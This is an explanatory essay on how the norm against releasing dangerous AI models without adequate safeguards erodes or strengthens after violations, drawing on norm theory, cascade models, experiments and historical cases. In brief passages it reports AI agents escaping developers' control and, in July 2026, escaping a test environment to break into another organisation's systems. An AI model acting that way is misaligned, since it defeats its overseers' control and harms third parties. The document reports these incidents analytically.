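# How norms against dangerous AI releases strengthen or erode after violations

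## What the release norm is and what counts as breaking it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models commonly test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm. The usual concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since 2023, when the first companies published policies on the subject, leading developers have come to share a loose expectation, the release norm, that a company should not release a model with such an ability without adequate safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make a model less likely to be misused or act harmfully, such as filters on dangerous requests or checks on who the customers are. The norm has few formal penalties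 behind it, so much depends on how other developers and outside observers react when someone breaks it.

### Norms, commitments and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, backed by disapproval or other penalties for those who do not. People deciding whether to obey a norm consider both what they expect others to do and what they believe others think they ought to do (Bicchieri and Xiao 2008). These two expectations can conflict. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri imagines a country where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribes are common and tolerated. Knowing that a citizen there disapproves of corruption would not be enough to predict whether that citizen will pay a bribe.

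On Bicchieri's account, people who follow a social norm prefer to do so only if enough others do too. Someone who tells the truth out of habit may not notice this condition until they move to a place where everyone lies. A developer's caution can be conditional in the same way. A company may accept a three-month delay to build safeguards if it expects its rivals to accept similar delays, but refuse otherwise.

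A voluntary commitment, unlike a norm, is an organisation's statement about its own future conduct. It contributes to a norm when others come to expect the organisation to keep its word and would think worse of it for failing. A norm can also exist without any such commitment. Laws differ from both because they carry formal penalties and apply to a company whatever its rivals do. The penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, ranging from gossip to open censure and ostracism in Bicchieri's description, and some norms are not enforced at all. Even an unenforced norm may have a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a view on which norms exist to make people accountable, by letting them praise and blame one another, whether or not their behaviour ends up well coordinated.

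### What the norm requires

The release norm is conditional. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, commits the company to holding back any model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model skilled in biology, for example, may be released once the company has made it hard enough to misuse. This norm is harder to police than a flat ban would be, because an observer needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how well they need to work. Developers have no common standard for either of the last two.

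They also measure danger differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. After a rival releases a model, OpenAI's 2021 baseline stays the same, but under Meta's wording a new model can hardly be the unique source of help that the rival's model already gives. Meta's wording therefore points towards marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, rather than total risk.

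These thresholds come from safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which capabilities call for which safeguards before release. A typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and sets the threshold at the level of ability where that path becomes a serious concern. In the version METR studied, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models against the threshold, preferably in a way that draws out their full abilities. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft and tighter limits on what users can obtain, and the company is supposed to delay release until those measures are ready.

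All twelve company frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 described safeguards for release, but only nine set conditions for halting a release. The three that did not were from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA. The company generally chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, although all twelve frameworks express some intention to set up internal or external oversight.

The widest written agreement on the norm is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say at what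 point it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets signatories change their approach later, provided they announce the change and give their reasons. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, that excludes a model half a year behind the leaders, however dangerous it may be.

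The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary promise. Even the promise to publish a framework had a mixed record. METR's December 2025 list, drawn up well after the deadline, omits six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

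### Forms of release

Developers can release a model in several ways, which differ in how much control they keep. With general access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on computers that the company controls or rents. With restricted access, the company admits only vetted users or organisations. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that only approved security customers could use it.

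A developer can release the same model both publicly and to a restricted group. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme. Vetting users replaces some of the protections that Anthropic left out of Mythos, so a restricted release of a dangerous model can satisfy the norm if the vetting is good enough.

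The remaining form of release is open weights. A trained model consists largely of numerical parameters, called weights, and some developers publish these for anyone to download, run and build on, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. AI researchers have long published their work. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes a scientific culture that expected them to post their software promptly so that others could check it and build on it. OpenAI departed from that custom when it released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and again when it later offered GPT-3 through an interface that it controlled.

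A company that hosts its own model can add a filter, cut off a customer or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Nobody could carry out such an order for open weights, because copies sit on machines the developer doesn't control or know about. Anyone with a copy can also modify the model and remove its safeguards. Theft has the same effect as publication, and eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey contain measures to protect the weights.

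A developer can stop further use of a hosted model by withdrawing it, which is not possible with open weights. But users keep any dangerous instructions they have already extracted, and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wide belief that Chinese developers have gained a great deal from distillation, though several of those developers dispute this.

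### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is one of the few companies able to build the most capable AI models. In late 2026 these companies are American. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the contenders for the lead, and Tom's Hardware also puts Meta ahead of Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

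The gap looks smaller when measured in days. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models' scores on a related index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap may be wider. Developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are therefore close enough behind that their releases affect what the leaders can achieve by holding back.

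### Four kinds of violation

The clearest violation occurs when a company's own framework calls for a certain safeguard once a model crosses a certain threshold, and the company releases a model that has crossed it without adding the safeguard. Outsiders can compare the framework with what the company did, but they often depend on the company for the test results that would show whether the model crossed the threshold.

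A company can avoid openly breaking the rule by reading it narrowly. It might argue that a limited preview is not a deployment, that an ambiguous test result falls short of the threshold, or that a model slightly behind the leaders is not "frontier" as the Seoul text uses the word. Some of these arguments are right. Words like "adequate" and "sufficiently" need interpreting, and an honest reading can look like an evasion to a rival. A narrow reading becomes a violation when it departs from what others understood the rule to mean.

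A violation is even harder to identify when the company rewrites its rule first. It lowers the requirement, publishes the new version with its reasons, and then releases a model that the old version would have held back. The release complies with the company's written policy, and the Seoul commitments expressly allow revisions. Some frameworks provide for such changes in advance through a competitor clause, which ties the company's safeguards to what its rivals do. A revision may correct a badly drawn threshold, but the company breaks the norm if other developers were still relying on the old rule and the new one allows a dangerous model to be released with inadequate protection.

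Some releases come from outsiders, developers that never accepted the norm. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen companies at Seoul. Zhipu was, so its releases belong to a different class, regardless of its record since. An outsider breaks no promise, and may be following the older custom that Shevlane describes, in which good researchers share what they build. Its release gives other developers reason to revise their view of what developers do, but need not change their view of what developers ought to do. Both views may change when a company that helped write the rule abandons it.

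A model's misbehavior during internal testing does not by itself break the release norm. CNA reported that in 2026 several AI agents, programs that act without constant human supervision, escaped their developers' control. Such an incident may reveal poor security or careless testing, but no company had decided to release the model. The norm becomes relevant if the developer later offers the same model to users without fixing what went wrong.

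### Signs of a norm's strength

Most research on whether norms are gaining or losing strength concerns states, so it should be applied to companies with some caution. Scholars in that field do not agree on how to measure norm strength, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, notes that different measures have often led to competing conclusions. Researchers often combine several dimensions, including legal status, compliance and the degree of agreement among the parties. For the release norm, four signs are useful: whether developers comply, whether anyone condemns a breach, how violators justify themselves, and whether the expectation becomes part of company rules or law.

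Compliance alone does not show that a release norm exists. Bicchieri observes that when a norm forbids an act, people usually do not see the act, and they cannot tell from its absence alone whether the norm is the cause. To find out, they have to learn what people believe and expect. A developer may keep its weights private to protect its revenue, or hold back a model because it is too expensive to run. Either decision looks like restraint, but the developer could reverse it when the business case changes. Because there are few frontier developers, a perfect record over a handful of releases may only mean that none of them has yet been seriously tempted to break the norm.

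A breach can make a norm look weaker than it is. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that a norm is stable as long as compliance stays fairly high and the parties still describe violations as violations. A government that breaks the ban on torture may even strengthen it, if the government claims a special exception or other states condemn what it did. But they also argue that constant violation eventually destroys the trust on which the norm rests, whatever people continue to say about it. Condemnation should count for even less when it comes from a rival AI company, because developers gain commercially when a competitor looks reckless.

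Justifications show what the violator still accepts. In an application dispute, the parties agree on the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case. A company that says its safeguards were adequate, for example, concedes that safeguards are necessary. In a validity dispute, the parties disagree about whether the norm is right at all, as when a company says developers should publish even dangerous models. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) compared disputes over several international norms in *International Norm Disputes* and found that norms tend to weaken when their validity is challenged and to stay robust when their application is challenged, as long as the application disputes do not become permanent. A violator may plead an exception without meaning it, but the plea still gives critics a standard to hold the company to next time.

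Writing the expectation into rules or law shows that it has gained support beyond the people who first promoted it, but also makes compliance harder to interpret. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and similar laws are due in New York and Illinois in 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company in California that follows the framework it wrote may be honouring the norm or avoiding a penalty.

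## How one violation leads to others

When one company breaks the release norm, a developer that held a model back because it expected its rivals to do the same may start to doubt that they will. If it then releases its own model, the remaining developers have a second violation to take into account, and some of them may also stop holding back. A violation has this effect only if other developers find out about it.

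### Conditional compliance

A violation can damage both of the expectations that compliance depends on in Bicchieri's account, that others will comply and that others think they ought to. *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this happens. People who see others break a norm may become less willing to keep it themselves, even if they approve of it as much as before. If they keep seeing violations, they may also come to think the conduct less wrong. A developer that has only become less willing to comply still wants a release norm but won't follow it alone, and it might comply again if its rivals did. One that has come to think violations less wrong has started to doubt that the norm is worth returning to.

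Not everyone's compliance depends on what others do, and the proportion of people whose compliance does can affect how far violations spread. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured conditional cooperation among 44 undergraduates in Zurich. The students formed groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

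Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, gave nothing whatever the others did. Another six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Even the conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves, and only 11.9% of the entries in their tables were higher than the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues expect contributions in such a group to keep falling if it plays repeatedly, because people who try to match the last round's average give slightly less than it. Their experiment had a single round, but the prediction fits the decline seen in most repeated versions of the game. Safeguards could weaken in the same way without any flagrant violation, if each developer tries to match its rivals' caution and falls a little short.

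### Thresholds and cascades

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes groups whose members differ in how many others must act before they join in. That number, or proportion, is a person's threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in.

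The same arithmetic applies to five developers who will break the release norm after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do so, respectively. These numbers are their thresholds. The violators in each round are all the developers whose threshold is no higher than the number of violators in the previous round. The process stops when that number stays the same from one round to the next.

| Violators so far | Developers willing to violate (thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | Developers willing to violate (thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4) |
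|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

With the original thresholds, all five developers defect. Raising one developer's threshold from 1 to 2 stops the cascade at one violator, even though the average threshold rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Nearly identical groups can therefore end up with very different numbers of violators. An observer might conclude from five defections that the industry had never cared about safeguards, or from a single defection that the other four developers had firm principles. Granovetter warns against both inferences, because a collective outcome is poor evidence of what the individuals wanted.

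The group with one violator is not secure either. If any second developer releases a dangerous model for an unrelated reason, such as a cash shortage or a botched test, the number of violators reaches two and the remaining three developers follow.

This sensitivity also appears when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Once it passes that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is unchanged.

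Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated what happens when they sometimes join too early or hold out too long. In groups of 1,000, these errors kept the cascade going despite any gaps in the thresholds, and everyone joined within about ten rounds. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. After 100 rounds, the share taking part still varied from group to group with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when everyone followed their threshold exactly. Small groups tend to have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer chances for someone to cross them by accident. With only a handful of AI developers, the industry's average attitude to safeguards is therefore a weaker guide to what will follow a violation than which company has the next-lowest threshold.

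Whether a company follows others in violating a norm also depends on whose violations it gives the most weight. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and an onlooker will join if the share of rioters seems to be at least 50%. The onlooker knows 20 of the people there, 15 of them rioters, and gives each acquaintance twice the weight of a stranger. The perceived share of rioters is then 52.5%, so the onlooker joins. A developer may likewise give more weight to a breach by its closest competitor than to one by a company half a year behind.

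The model takes the thresholds as given, treats joining the riot as a yes-or-no decision and, in its simplest version, assumes that nobody leaves. Developers, however, can weaken a safeguard by degrees and later restore it. Their thresholds are also largely hidden, although a competitor clause comes close to disclosing one.

### Experiments on observed violations

Thresholds concern the number of violators, but people also see others behave well. Bicchieri and colleagues tested how both kinds of example affected 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student chose a charity and made one decision about it in each of 20 rounds. The student and the charity each started every round with 100 units, worth $10, and the student could give to the charity, take from it or do neither. In separate surveys, students said taking was inappropriate, yet between 42% and 45% of participants did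 it in the first round. No student's decision affected another student's money, so they had no strategic reason to copy each other.

Students who never saw what others did behaved much the same throughout. Those who could see the choices of one or three other group members took, on average, 21.9 units more than they had in the first round. For every unit the others took, a student gave about 0.24 units less in the following round, while the others' generosity had no detectable effect. Bicchieri and colleagues had expected this asymmetry because following a good example requires a sacrifice, which makes the example convenient to ignore.

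The result was different in groups that also learned which members had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team, a slight sign of common ground. These students copied giving about as much as taking, and their donations fell by only 7.5 units from the first round. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no version with random labels, so the extra information itself may account for part of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that a norm can survive some violations without punishment if people see both violators and compliers as members of their own group.

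*Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, traces the erosion to changed beliefs about the norm. People who had complied at the start changed most, while those who were already breaking the norm carried on as before. If developers respond similarly, a violation weakens compliance mostly among the careful companies, and publicising how widespread violations are could weaken it further.

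A breach of one norm may also weaken others. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) describes six experiments on passers-by in the Dutch city of Groningen. In each, the researchers arranged for people to see, or in one case hear, that someone had broken a rule, and recorded how many then broke a different one.

| Sign that others had broken a rule | Conduct recorded | Without the sign | With the sign |
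|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence | Trespassing | 27% | 82% |
| Abandoned shopping carts | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| Sound of illegal fireworks | Littering | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues attribute the pattern to competing goals. When people see others act inappropriately, they care less about acting appropriately themselves, and convenience and gain influence them more. By that reasoning, if a developer broke its promise to publish a safety framework, its rivals could become less restrained about releases too.

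The evidence is much weaker than those percentages suggest. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticises the experiments for confounding factors, possible observer bias and repeated statistical testing, which inflates the risk of false positives. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, repeated and extended the work with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller effect. In Seattle, Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left stamped letters containing a visible $5 bill near mailboxes and recorded what 2,786 passers-by did. Litter and graffiti barely changed the theft rate (1.6% to 1.8%) but reduced the share of people who posted the letter from 10.0% to 6.2%.

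Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014) had more success in Germany. In their three field experiments, violations encouraged further violations of the same norm and of different ones, but only when people had little to lose by breaking the rule. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, the Groningen team later reported that people behaved better after watching someone restore order than in a place that was simply orderly (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2013).

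### From students to companies

A company deciding whether to release a frontier model has a lot at stake, so Keuschnigg and Wolbring's result is a reason to doubt that companies copy each other's violations as readily as pedestrians do. The students in Philadelphia decided alone and anonymously, with no more than $10 to gain or lose. A company's decision involves executives, lawyers and a board, and the company has to answer for it publicly to customers and investors. This process may slow imitation, or the people involved may come up with respectable reasons for it.

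The larger difference is that AI developers compete for the same customers. Bicchieri and colleagues deliberately kept each student's choice from affecting another's earnings so that they could isolate the influence of example. A company that drops a safeguard after a rival's release may have changed its mind about the norm, or it may be losing sales, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. A two-player experiment about an AI race comes closer to the companies' position because each player's choice affects the other's prospects.

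The laboratory results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. They give good reason to expect that many decision-makers will comply only conditionally, and that they will notice a rival's violation more readily than its restraint. The finding on common ground could point either way, because researchers at rival developers often share training and professional ties, but their employers are competitors, and company leaders are aware of this without a prompt like the baseball question.

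### When a harmless breach becomes the baseline

A norm can also erode inside a single organisation, even without a rival to imitate. The organisation repeatedly departs from its own safety norm without anything going wrong, until its staff regard the departure as normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. For years engineers had documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. NASA, the US space agency, was also behind schedule. Its engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. On the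 night of 27 January, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather. NASA launched the next morning anyway, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

In Vaughan's account, the experienced managers and engineers who approved the launch believed it was safe. In the threshold model, by contrast, a developer weighs the pros and cons and chooses to defect. People who have normalized a deviation think they are complying, so they are likely to find an accusation of breaking the norm unfair.

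Developers make a mistake when they treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Suppose every release with inadequate safeguards carried an independent 5% chance of serious harm. Five such releases would still all pass without incident about 77% of the time. The developer would then have a clean record and a persuasive internal case for relaxing safeguards further, even though the risk of each release had not changed.

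A clean record can also influence other companies. In the example with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the cascade stopped because no developer was willing to be the second violator. If the first violator's model causes no visible harm for a year, one of the two developers with a threshold of 2 may decide that the risk was exaggerated and that a single precedent is enough. Its threshold falls to 1, and all five defect. So a norm that seemed to survive a violation can fail later without any new provocation.

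Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers now work under the conditions that produced such drift at NASA, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and at Boeing before its two 737 MAX crashes. Competition makes safety testing look like an obstacle to release. Staff take good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that a model is safe. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or sway the people who decide on a launch. Outside oversight is weak, and the comparison with Boeing is most convincing on this point. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies now similarly judge their own models against their own frameworks.

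None of this establishes that a developer has lowered a standard because an earlier breach did no harm. Barkett and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. Their three cases are all famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. They concede that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety frameworks could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. AI developers are more alert to this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing were, but awareness did not prevent the *Challenger* disaster, since engineers already knew about the problem with the O-rings.

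Their most recent example does not fit normalization well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's systems. This is known as the Hugging Face incident, after the platform for sharing AI models. The escape would count as normalization only if staff had noticed earlier warnings and explained them away. An incident this visible may even interrupt normalization, which depends on the lack of visible harm.

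Barkett and colleagues propose using the published revisions of safety frameworks to tell learning from normalization. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If companies are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, become more permissive, and entrench the provisions that let a company adjust to its rivals. The test is sensible but will be hard to apply. Rival launches are frequent, so a revision made for good scientific reasons may well come soon after one, and a company can cite new safety evidence for a change it wanted for commercial reasons. A more telling sign of normalization would be a company relaxing the same requirement several times, each time citing the uneventful record of the models it had released under the previous version.

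## When a violation leaves a norm stronger

A violation can also strengthen a norm. Other people may condemn the breach, spell out what the rule requires and set penalties for future breaches. A developer that was tempted to follow the violator then has to consider these consequences, so its threshold for joining in may rise. Even the violator can help by making excuses, since doing so acknowledges that there is a rule.

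### How condemnation sharpens a rule

In 1895 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that crime is a normal part of every healthy society, partly because people who unite against an offence reaffirm the values they share. Smetana and Onderco (2019) apply this idea to international politics in *Bringing the outsiders in*. They also draw on Kai Erikson, a later sociologist, who thought that by censuring an act, a community strengthens the rule against it and shows the limits of acceptable conduct.

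One accuser, even a powerful one, is rarely enough to turn others against a violator. From the early 1990s the United States tried to isolate Iran over its human rights abuses and nuclear programme, but European governments kept their economic ties with Iran and in 2002 began negotiating a trade agreement. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, listed 13 violations of Iran's commitments. Many European leaders adopted the American view only after the agency referred the case to the UN Security Council in 2006. If one AI company accuses another of a reckless release, others may likewise ignore the accusation until someone without a commercial stake confirms it.

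Condemnation also has to produce a judgment that people can apply to later cases. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, describes how courts and expert committees do this. They establish what happened, decide whether it broke the norm and record their decision. Later panels can then cite the decision as a precedent, and governments can write its reasoning into a treaty. Lesch stresses that somebody has to determine that a violation occurred, because violations are not obvious in themselves. No institution has that task for AI releases across the industry, so a disputed release may end with conflicting press statements and no finding.

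### Application disputes and validity disputes

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how public argument affects a norm. Some hold that any public challenge weakens a norm, even if its defenders win. Others think norms gain legitimacy when people argue over what they mean. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect depends on whether the dispute is over the norm's application or its validity.

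A 2008 cyclone in Myanmar led to an application dispute over the "responsibility to protect". Under this norm, which the members of the United Nations accepted in 2005, states must protect their people from atrocities such as genocide, and other states should act if they fail. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after the cyclone, France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the norm. Other governments rejected his view that it applied. Their debate made the norm more precise by establishing that it does not generally cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm.

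Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more of these disputes when a norm is abstract and when it requires an action instead of forbidding one. The release norm has both features, because "adequate" is vague and developers have to build the safeguards. Frequent arguments over whether a particular model was safe enough to release are therefore to be expected, and they do not by themselves show that the norm is decaying. The norm is in danger if these arguments are never settled, because people cannot recognise or condemn a violation when they cannot tell what the norm requires.

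Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, also distinguishes the norm that people invoke from the action they claim it supports. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. Two developers may both appeal to safety while one publishes its weights, arguing that defenders need them, and the other keeps its weights private. Two others may both keep their weights private, the first for safety and the second to protect its revenue, but only the first is likely to object when another company publishes a dangerous model.

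### Fairness and power in six disputes

Zimmermann and colleagues studied six disputes to find out when contested norms weaken. Four are contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the duty to prosecute grave crimes under the International Criminal Court's treaty. The other two concern practices that states eventually abandoned: the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels. Norms weakened mainly when challengers attacked their validity.

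Whaling shows how a dispute over applying a norm can turn into a dispute over whether the norm is justified. The International Whaling Commission passed its moratorium in 1982, with exceptions for scientific research and for hunting by indigenous peoples. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States threatened to restrict the seafood imports and fishing rights of countries that continued. But American pressure had not persuaded everyone that whaling was wrong. The argument shifted to the ban itself, and in 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial hunting.

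In the four contemporary cases, Zimmermann and colleagues trace the shift towards validity disputes to whether states thought international institutions treated them fairly. The ICC is the clearest example. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) follows the dispute from the court's pursuit of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union at first worked within the rules. It asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case for the sake of peace talks, as the court's treaty allows, but the council only took note of the request. African states then proposed letting the UN General Assembly grant such suspensions, but failed to win a majority.

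Frustration spread to countries that the court was not investigating. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to cooperate in arresting al-Bashir, who made more than 75 trips abroad after the court charged him. Some governments began to call the court a colonial instrument, and the union later urged its members to leave, though only Burundi did. Lesch and colleagues argue that the critics' interest in escaping prosecution, though real, cannot explain why so many other states joined them.

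In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. One reason, Lesch and colleagues suggest, is that strong states may attack a norm's validity from the outset because they have less to fear from shaming and more hope of changing the rule. AI developers that had no part in writing the release norm may come to see it as a way to protect the companies that did. Because no common institution can hear their complaint, the outcome may depend heavily on how capable their models are.

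Disputing a norm's validity can be worthwhile even if it weakens the norm, because a strong norm isn't necessarily a good one. People ended the slave trade by denying that it was acceptable, and a developer that challenges the release norm could conceivably be right that some models are safer if released publicly.

### The prohibition of torture

International treaties forbid torture without exception, even in war or a national emergency. Governments have broken this rule many times, and Lesch shows how findings against four of those governments shaped what the rule now means.

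In 1967 army officers seized power in Greece, and reports of torture soon followed. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands filed complaints with the European Commission on Human Rights, which heard witnesses from both sides and visited Greece. The commission concluded in 1969 that the regime practised torture. European human rights law had banned torture without defining it, so the commission had to write a definition, the first by an international body. The UN General Assembly relied on that definition in a 1975 declaration, and the definition also influenced the 1984 UN Convention against Torture.

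Condemning a violation can still give later violators an excuse if the condemnation draws the line in the wrong place. In 1971 British forces in Northern Ireland interrogated detainees with "five techniques": hooding, white noise, forced standing against a wall, and deprivation of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights called this torture, but in 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was illegal inhuman treatment, not severe enough to count as torture. Israel later cited the judgment to defend what it called "moderate physical pressure", and American government lawyers cited it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. British forces themselves used the five techniques again in the early 2000s.

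The American case was the hardest test. Between 2002 and 2008, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held 119 people in secret and subjected 39 of them to "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding. President George W. Bush said the country did not torture. Justice Department lawyers argued in confidential memos that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the president's wartime powers overrode the treaties in any case.

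This looked like a dispute over the ban's application, because the government accepted the ban but denied that it covered these acts. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, instead call it covert validity contestation. Allowing no exceptions is central to the norm, so anyone who claims an exception for terrorism rejects the norm while professing to respect it. An AI company could do the same by calling its safeguards "adequate" while defining the word so loosely that any release would qualify. One way to expose such a definition is to ask what it would still forbid if every developer adopted it.

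The international response took years to form. Dutch officials raised the treatment of detainees at every human rights meeting with the United States from August 2002 to August 2003, with little effect, and by 2004 many European officials had stopped raising it in formal settings. They raised it again, with more coordination, after the Abu Ghraib photographs, the leaked memos and press reports of secret prisons. In 2006 the United States defended its position before the UN Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the torture convention. The committee rejected its arguments and told it to withdraw the techniques. In 2008 the committee issued General Comment No. 2, a guideline that rules out exceptions for terrorism and applies the ban to any territory a state controls in practice.

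American officials disputed the committee's authority but kept attending. By 2008 they had almost entirely stopped contesting the norm, and the Obama administration withdrew the techniques soon afterwards. Lesch and colleagues partly credit the committee's procedure, which reviews every member state on the same terms and lets each one reply. They acknowledge other causes, including doubts within the American government about whether the techniques worked.

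### Did the torture norm weaken?

Scholars disagree about how much damage the United States did. The Duck of Minerva blog post *death to norms* (2012) highlights a claim in a 2009 article by McKeown that the Bush administration promoted a rival norm as well as breaking the existing one. On this account, the administration recast a humanitarian question as one of national security, the reverse of what campaigners against landmines had done. Kutz's *How Norms Die* (2014) argues that the American bans on torture and assassination had seemed firmly established but stopped being effective limits on policy. Kutz thinks democracies are good at adopting such norms but bad at keeping them, because public panic can override the professionals who uphold them. *How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), in Ethics & International Affairs, cites opinion polls as the best evidence for this view, since most Americans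 seemed to accept torture in at least some circumstances.

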